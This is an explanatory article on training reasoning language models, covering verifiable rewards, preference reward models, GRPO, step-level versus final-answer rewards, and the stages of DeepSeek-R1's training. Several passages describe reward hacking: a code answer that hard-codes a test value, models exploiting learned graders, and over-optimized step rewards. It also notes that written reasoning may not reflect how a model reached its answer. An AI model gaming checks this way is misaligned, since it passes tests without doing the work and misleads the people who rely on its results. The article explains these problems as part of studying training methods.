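# Training language models first for verifiable reasoning and then for human preferences

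## What are the two stages, and what does each one reward?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may add four more quiz questions. The work of turning this model into an assistant is called post-training. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning in stages. The reasoning stage rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a calculation or code that passes its tests. The preference stage rewards answers that score highly with a model of what people prefer.

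Before either stage, developers usually do a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce each answer token by token, much as in pretraining but on far better material. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts to prepare GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Imitation teaches the model a lot, but only what the examples contain. Written solutions to mathematics problems, for instance, seldom show the author doubting a step and going back to check it.

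Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, called its reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. This only requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and the two stages differ in how they do that.

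### Rewards that a program computes

A verifiable reward comes from a rule or a program. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, write it as a function of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10; most developers use 1.

Lambert's course slides, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, give the example of adding up all the primes below 20, which makes 77. Suppose a model answers four times. Two attempts reach 77, one counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78, and one omits 2 and reaches 75. A program finds the final number in each attempt, compares it with 77, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, required the model to put its final answer in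 a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that it would be easy to find. They also gave a separate format reward for enclosing the reasoning, the working that precedes the answer, in designated tags.

The program doesn't check the working, so an attempt that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward of 1 as a correct derivation. A reward based only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step.

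Code is checked by running it. In Lambert's example, the model must write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, and the check is whether the tenth is 55. A function that returns 55 for every input would also pass. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The usual defence is a larger set of tests that the model cannot see. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 17,000 competition problems with hidden tests of both correctness and speed. For problems whose official tests were not public, its researchers had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs. They discarded tests that known correct programs failed and kept those that exposed known faulty programs.

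DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics problems all have a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. The researchers left out proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. Other tasks can be checked but involve hardly any reasoning. About half of the verifiable prompts in Tülu 3 included constraints on the form of the answer, and Lambert and colleagues wrote a function to check each type of constraint.

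Verifiable rewards use a fixed rule, which gives a model far fewer ways to exploit it than a learned score does. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a chapter of university lecture notes, overstates this advantage by claiming that such rewards eliminate the problem of optimizing a stand-in for what one really wants. A correct final answer is still a stand-in for sound reasoning, and a passed test suite is a stand-in for a working program. Lambert and colleagues found cases of over-optimization on their constraint prompts, where an answer can satisfy the constraint as written and still be poor.

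### Rewards learned from preferences

No program can mark an answer to "Explain opportunity cost in economics", another of Lambert's examples, but people can say which of two explanations they prefer. A reward model trained on many such comparisons can then score any answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs.

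The reward model is itself a language model, except that it ends in a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Developers fit it to the pairs with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models from the chip company NVIDIA, state it this way for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

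$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y^+)}}{e^{\,r(x,y^+)}+e^{\,r(x,y^-)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log P$ over all the pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores that answer 1 point lower, so the correction is larger in the second case.

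The formula uses only the differences between reward-model scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all of them would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. Unlike a verifiable reward of 1, which means the answer is correct, a reward-model score of 1 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers.

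The scores also estimate preferences on which people disagree. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some contractors. The models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the other contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. Both figures are close to the contractors' own rate of agreement, but the models were still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs. For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, an earlier DeepSeek model compared the responses instead of people.

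### From rewards to updates: GRPO

The reward measures how good an answer was, and the training algorithm determines how the model changes in response. Both stages can use the same algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. An answer counts as good if it earns more than predicted. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, and its predictions are hard to make for long reasoning texts, because the model being trained may later retract what it wrote early on.

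*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the prediction with a comparison. For each question $q$, the model samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1,\dots,o_G$, and these receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

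$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the answer shares this one number. Training then adjusts the model $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it.

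Without the clipping and the last term, the objective would simply raise the probability of answers with positive advantage and lower that of the rest. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a common value, the objective stops rewarding increases in a good answer's probability once it has risen by 20%, and stops rewarding decreases in a bad answer's probability once it has fallen by 20%. Guo and colleagues instead set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. They warn that a low value cuts off learning for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable. Wang and colleagues make a single update per batch, so the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

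The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself, often the version that entered the stage. Ouyang and colleagues used it to keep the model from over-optimizing the reward model, which has learned from ordinary answers and may give a high score to a strange one. That danger is smaller with a verifiable reward, so developers have weakened the penalty. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1, where the researchers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. With the estimator in both papers, an answer that has become ten times as likely as under the reference gets a penalty of about 1.4 before weighting. Multiplied by 0.001, that is negligible beside advantages of around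 1. Lambert reports that mathematics runs now usually set $\beta$ to zero, while the penalty is coming back for models that carry out long tasks with tools. Wang and colleagues dropped the term from all their stages, so the preference stage does not strictly need it either.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it uses fewer resources. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement compares the two on a set of competition mathematics problems and finds that PPO does considerably worse at its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning of one parameter.

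### A right answer and a slight preference

The four attempts at the sum of primes earned rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If a reward model scores four explanations of opportunity cost at 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.014.

| | Rewards | Distance from average | Advantages |
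|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of primes | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Opportunity cost | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48, 0.50 | +0.02, 0, −0.02, 0 | +1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.04 between the best and worst explanations means people would choose the best one only 51% of the time. Yet the best explanation is reinforced more strongly than a correct sum. Dividing by the group's spread makes a slight preference count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

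The effect is exact when a group contains just two reward values. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out that the advantages then depend only on how many answers received each value. Scores of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 would therefore produce the same advantages as the sums, +1, −1, −1 and +1. The advantages would also be the same whether a correct answer received 1 or, as in Tülu 3, 10.

Reward-model scores come in arbitrary units, and dividing by their spread keeps updates at a steady size. But the scores contain errors, which *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models as noise added to an answer's true quality. When several answers are about equally good, most of the spread between their scores is noise, and dividing by that spread enlarges the noise to the size of a real difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower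 bound on the error in such updates, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

Li and colleagues also tested training without the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on 10,000 prompts from real users, using scores from a reward model. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which another language model picks the better of two answers. Dropping the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval and from 61.1% to 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts. It made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were 0 or 1. These results match the noise account's predictions, but the comparison rests on one trained model per setting, and the error ranges on Arena-Hard overlap slightly.

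With verifiable rewards, dividing by the standard deviation has a different side effect, which is to change how much each question counts. If seven of eight answers are correct, the seven each receive +0.38 and the one failure receives −2.65. Without the division, they would receive +0.125 and −0.875. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO scales a question's update by the standard deviation itself, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), and that is largest when the group splits evenly. The seven-to-one question carries about 66% of the weight of an even split with the division and 44% without it. The division therefore makes lopsided questions count for more, but still less than evenly split ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, overstates this when it describes the formula as strongest on questions that are almost decided and very weak on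 contested ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division.

If the answers in a question's group are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so many developers filter out such questions beforehand. In the preference stage, reward models rarely give different answers identical scores, so nearly every group produces an update, even when a reader wouldn't notice any difference between the answers.

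### Where the two stages came from

Researchers first used human comparisons as a reward for training on simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and later on text summarization. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. They trained the model on example answers, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. This became the standard recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

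Rewarding correct mathematics was also an old idea when Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in November 2024. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checking function. Their run was small, with about 30,000 prompts, and followed training on preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a precursor of later reasoning models.

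By then OpenAI had released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, without publishing how it was trained. DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025, with open weights and a paper describing its training, which appeared in *Nature* that September. R1's training combined both kinds of reward at large scale, starting with verifiable rewards and adding preferences near the end.

### Why developers keep them apart

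The strongest argument for separate stages is that learned reward models are less reliable than checkers on reasoning tasks, even though a single run on mixed prompts would seem simpler if one algorithm can handle both rewards. Guo and colleagues refused to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Wang and colleagues likewise keep mathematics and competitive programming out of their preference stage, since a reward model judges such answers less dependably than a checker does. When they left the mathematics prompts in during an early experiment, the score on a mathematics competition fell by 2%, a small and preliminary result but in the expected direction.

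Answers also differ in length. The roughly 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 average about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code, against 1,400 for general prompts such as creative writing. Generating answers takes most of the computing time in this kind of training, and with a mixed batch, training may have to wait for the longest answers after the short ones are finished. A difficult proof-like calculation also needs a much higher length limit than a letter or a recipe. Separate stages let developers choose that limit, and other settings, for one kind of task at a time.

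The third difference is the speed of checking, which also varies within verifiable reasoning. Comparing two mathematical answers symbolically is almost instant. Running a program against its tests is orders of magnitude slower, and a reward model has to process the whole answer. Judged by speed, code fits as poorly with mathematics as preferences do, and Wang and colleagues split their training into five stages: preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering.

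Lambert calls the clean division into two stages a teaching device that is rare in practice, now that developers mix several kinds of reward. In its final stage, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was still trained on checkable problems as well as on preferences. The rewards remain distinct even when they are mixed, because a checker still scores answers to mathematics problems while a reward model scores responses to requests such as writing a poem.

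### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks appear repeatedly in the published results. Scores for mathematics, code and science are usually pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. This share is often averaged over many attempts to reduce the effect of luck.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students | The final number must match |
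| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, sorted by date so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data | The program must pass the tests |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a web search does not easily answer; "Diamond" is the hardest subset | The chosen option must match |
| IFEval | Instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a required format | A program checks each constraint |
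| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests drawn from people's conversations with chatbots | A language model compares the answer with a baseline model's |
| AlpacaEval | General instructions to an assistant | A language model picks the better of two answers; version 2.0 can correct for length |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions with one accepted answer | The answer must agree with the reference |

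## Can the reasoning steps be checked, or only the final answer?

Most reasoning stages check only the final answer, and *ConsensusBench* (2026) calls this the dominant way of training language models to reason. Programs, people and other models can also check the steps, and researchers have trained models on such checks since 2022. But checking the steps of solutions written in ordinary prose is expensive or unreliable. In the best-controlled comparison so far, rewarding only the final answer produced better models for the same amount of computing.

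### How credit reaches the tokens

Suppose a model adds up the primes below 20 like this:

1. The primes below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.
2. The first four add up to 18.
3. The last four add up to 59.
4. 18 + 59 = 77.

The first four add up to 17, not 18, and the last four add up to 60, not 59. The two errors cancel, so the final number matches and the outcome reward is 1. If half the answers in the group are correct, GRPO gives this one an advantage of +1. Every token receives that advantage, including the "18" and the "59", so training makes both mistakes more likely.

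Step rewards let the credit vary within an answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, write the credit of token $h$ in answer $g$ as

$$c_{g,h}=A_g+w_{g,h}$$

where $A_g$ is the usual advantage and $w_{g,h}$ is an extra term for the token's step. A step checker might set this term to −2 for a faulty step and 0 for a sound one. The checker is often a process reward model, which is a model trained to score steps.

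Another approach estimates how much progress each step makes. It cuts the solution off after each step, has the model finish it several times, and measures how often the final answer is correct. The extra term for each step is the change in that success rate. In the table, the rate is assumed to be 50% at the start, 75% after step 1, 25% after step 2, and 100% after steps 3 and 4.

| Step | Sound? | Credit from the final answer alone | Credit with a step checker | Credit with estimated progress |
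|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List of primes | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1.25 |
| 2. First four make 18 | No | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 3. Last four make 59 | No | +1 | −1 | +1.75 |
| 4. 18 + 59 = 77 | Yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Estimated progress gives the second mistake the most credit, because adding 59 to the 18 already in the solution gives 77. The step checker penalizes both mistakes. It passes step 4, where the addition is correct, but many labelling schemes mark every step after the first error as wrong.

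Some methods score each step but still give every token in a solution the same credit. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that averages the step scores and combines this average with a score for the final answer's correctness. With equal weights, the solution above would earn 0.75, since half its steps are sound and its final answer is correct, while a clean derivation would earn 1. This ranks the two solutions correctly, but the "18" still gets the same credit as the list of primes.

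### The first comparisons

Models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days at six a day. The model wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

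The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The model got 23.5% of final answers wrong after reinforcement learning on final answers, and 22.3% wrong after learning to imitate human worked solutions. The two methods differed much more in how often the model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Human annotators found faulty steps in 19.8% of correct answers after reinforcement learning and 11.4% after imitation.

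The models in that comparison also differ in whether they were trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. A closer comparison starts from the imitation model in both cases and applies reinforcement learning with a reward model. When the reward model had learned from human step labels, 12.9% of final answers were wrong and 3.8% of the correct ones had faulty steps. When it had learned only from final answers, the figures were 12.7% and 3.4%. Given how often the annotators disagreed, these results are indistinguishable.

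A likely reason is that the reward model trained on final answers had also learned to recognize bad steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

On harder problems, step labels had a clear advantage. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label solutions written by a model based on GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative, stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The OpenAI team trained a process reward model on it and used the model to score each solution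 by the probability that all its steps were correct. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question to choose from, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

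These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the attempt as wrong and much more from one that locates the error.

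However, they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is only about choosing among finished answers. Reinforcement learning is a much harder test for a learned grader, because the answers keep changing in whatever direction raises the score.

### Step labels without people

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labels with estimated progress. For each step, a second model finished the solution $N$ times, giving final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. A "soft" label is the share of these that match the correct answer $a^*$, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does:

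$$y_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*],\qquad y_{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if some } a_j=a^*\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With four continuations, hard labels agreed with human ones on 86% of 160 steps. Accuracy fell with more continuations, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues suspect that false positives were the cause. Given enough attempts to finish a solution, a model will sometimes recover from a mistaken step, and one recovery is enough for that step to be labeled 1. With eight attempts, the step that wrongly gives 18 as the sum of 2, 3, 5 and 7 could easily be labeled correct.

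The team trained a process reward model on hard labels and then used it for reinforcement learning. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward model trained on final answers, it reached 81.8% and 31.3% on the two benchmarks. This is evidence that step scores can help during training as well as in choosing answers. But both rewards came from learned models, and the experiment did not include reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, which reasoning stages now use.

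### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek researchers helped to build Math-Shepherd, yet R1's reasoning stage rewarded final answers and not steps. The original version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the reasons under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts":

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A long reasoning text full of false starts and second thoughts doesn't divide as neatly as the sum above.
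- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps.
- A learned grader leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The researchers found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with the OpenAI result. But they judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the computing it required. They published no figures for these attempts, and they say their failure doesn't show the approach cannot work.

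### Newer ways to check a step

Proof assistants such as Lean meet all three objections, but only for formal proofs. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, so the steps have exact boundaries. Lean checks whether each tactic is valid, so the model has no learned grader to exploit.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these checks into rewards. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the failing tactic and everything after it get another. They subtract the group's average success rate from each score and add the result to the credit of the tactic's first token. On the MiniF2F benchmark, with 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7%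 to 59.2%. On ProofNet it stayed at about 19%. They report that step rewards beat outcome rewards in most of their settings. Errors cannot cancel out here because one invalid tactic makes the whole proof fail, so the step rewards help only by showing where a failed proof went wrong.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in prose. Claude models wrote each step as both a sentence and a Lean tactic. Lean checked the tactic, and the result became the sentence's label. This produced 152,005 labels without human work. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. The Lean-trained verifier also scored higher on three of four outside benchmarks.

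The labels are still noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples from the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error without seeing the labels, and it judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that many of these steps were correct but their Lean versions failed for formal reasons. The verifier was only modestly better than random choice at selecting among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, picking a correct one 35.9% of the time against 32.4%. The team suggests using such verifiers as rewards but hasn't tried it.

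One of their control experiments is relevant to the reasoning stage. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised the same small model's success at solving problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but left its ability to label proof steps unchanged at 48%.

Ordinary programs can check some steps too. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation declares the types of its inputs and outputs, and a program checks that the model follows them. This needs no labels, but a type check alone would accept 18 in place of 17, since both are whole numbers. *ConsensusBench* instead splits the outcome into intermediate results that a program can verify. Such a checker could compare the first subtotal with 17, but a correct solution might group the primes differently and never contain 17.

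Reasoning judges, which write a critique of each step before giving a verdict, are more flexible. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such critics outperform process reward models, which do poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The judge in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) was trained on labels written by Gemini 3 Pro and is given the correct final answer. But a judge is still a learned grader, so DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) keeps the final-answer check and uses learned step scores only alongside it.

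### The cost of estimating progress

Estimated progress needs no learned grader, but it does need a great many extra tokens. Singh and colleagues measured whether the reward is worth them. They made 1,668 training runs on six small models and wrote down their main hypotheses beforehand. Their step reward cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on MATH problems, the result depended on what the two methods had in common:

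| What both methods had equal amounts of | Accuracy with the step reward, compared with final-answer reward |
|---|---|
| Updates to the model | 1.5 points higher |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |

Only the comparison by tokens was a planned main test. The results reversed because the continuations used 91% of the tokens, so on the same token budget, training on steps made 50 updates while training on final answers made 584.

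Versions of the step reward that needed less compute compared better with the final-answer method. With one continuation per cut, the step reward trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. A small model that predicted the success rate without any continuations ended at best 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens and 0.7 behind at equal time. When the team gave four variants as much training time as the final-answer method, all four scored lower, the closest two by 1.1 points.

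Giving the step reward a large weight lowered the score by 12.4 points, even with equal numbers of updates. By the team's own measure, the reward still pointed towards higher accuracy, so the team suspects over-optimization. If that is right, a model can over-optimize step rewards even when they don't come from a learned grader.

These results may not carry over to large reasoning models. The solutions were at most 768 tokens long, while R1's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100. Finding the faulty step is more useful in a long solution, but each continuation also takes more compute. An earlier method called VinePPO, with nine continuations per step, had outperformed GRPO in its developers' tests. Singh and colleagues' adaptation of it was one of the two that trailed by 1.1 points, though they changed much of the training recipe. The results are also not evidence against using Lean,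 which checks a tactic without generating extra tokens.

### A correct step may not have produced the answer

Checking a step's validity and estimating its contribution are different measurements, and a reward for one doesn't guarantee the other. Under PRM800K's labelling rules, "neutral" was only for steps that were valid but made no progress. In Kim and Yun's scheme, a valid tactic early in a failed proof gets the same score whether or not it brought the proof closer to completion. A wrong step can also contribute a great deal, as the 59 did.

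Showing that a step is valid also doesn't show that the model relied on it. A model that has memorized the sum 77 could write flawless working that played no part in its answer. Estimated progress would reveal this case, because the success rate would be 100% from the start and no step would change it. Uesato and colleagues caution more generally that most of the reasoning happens inside the network and that the written version need not represent it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, who trained models to write explanations that conveyed a verifier's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict without reflecting how the model had reached its answer. Step rewards alone therefore cannot ensure that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer, although they can make that reasoning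 sounder.

### Steps first and preferences later

None of these projects rewarded individual reasoning steps first and then trained the model on human preferences. DeepSeek-R1's preference stage came last, but its earlier stages did not reward individual steps. Math-Shepherd and the Lean provers use step rewards, but they are specialized mathematics models with no preference stage.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, mostly at Meta, train a judge with verifiable rewards and then use its comparisons between answers to train a second model. They report better results than with either conventional reward models or rule-based checkers. The judge reasons before it decides, but it compares whole answers and doesn't score the steps within them.

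## What did each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training change?

Training on checkable problems gave DeepSeek-R1 most of its skill in mathematics, and fine-tuning made its answers readable. The final stage, which rewarded both correct and preferred answers, had its largest effect on benchmarks where a judge picks the better answer. DeepSeek published scores for five models from different points in the process, which roughly show the effect of each stage. The causes are harder to separate because fine-tuning restarted from the pretrained model twice and the final stage combined two kinds of reward.

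R1's training became a template for later pipelines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the de facto reference for training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, although the book describes only the first two of its four stages. *What Broke & Why* points out that Alibaba's later Qwen3 models were trained with the same alternation of imitation and reinforcement. R1's scores are now of historical interest. In January 2025, it scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%.

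### Where each stage started

All five models go back to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a reward for keeping to one language |
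| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected examples |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then with preference rewards as well |

R1-Zero was a separate experiment, and none of its trained parameters went into R1. Instead, the researchers turned its solutions into training examples for Dev1. They used Dev2's outputs in the same way to train Dev3. The second round of fine-tuning started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to both *DeepSeek-R1* and the supplement by Guo and colleagues, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it as continuing from Dev2.

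Guo and colleagues report the following scores. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which uses the programming-contest site's scale for human contestants. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot tests practical programming.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
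| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| SimpleQA (English) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
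| SimpleQA (Chinese) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

### R1-Zero: verifiable rewards alone

For R1-Zero, the DeepSeek team skipped the usual fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because it hypothesized that human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could discover. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, or more than five million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

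The reasoning texts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and answer length and scores both jumped. Some of the late increase in "wait" may therefore come from the higher limit.

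Reinforcement learning built this ability on what the model had learned in pretraining. According to Guo and colleagues, the pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this data let the pretrained model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. When they tried reinforcement learning earlier on two much smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without any meaningful improvement on AIME.

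R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It switched between English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning, then gave only the final answer, with no explanation. Instruction following also got worse during this training, with the IFEval score falling from 58.6% for DeepSeek-V3-Base to 46.6% for R1-Zero.

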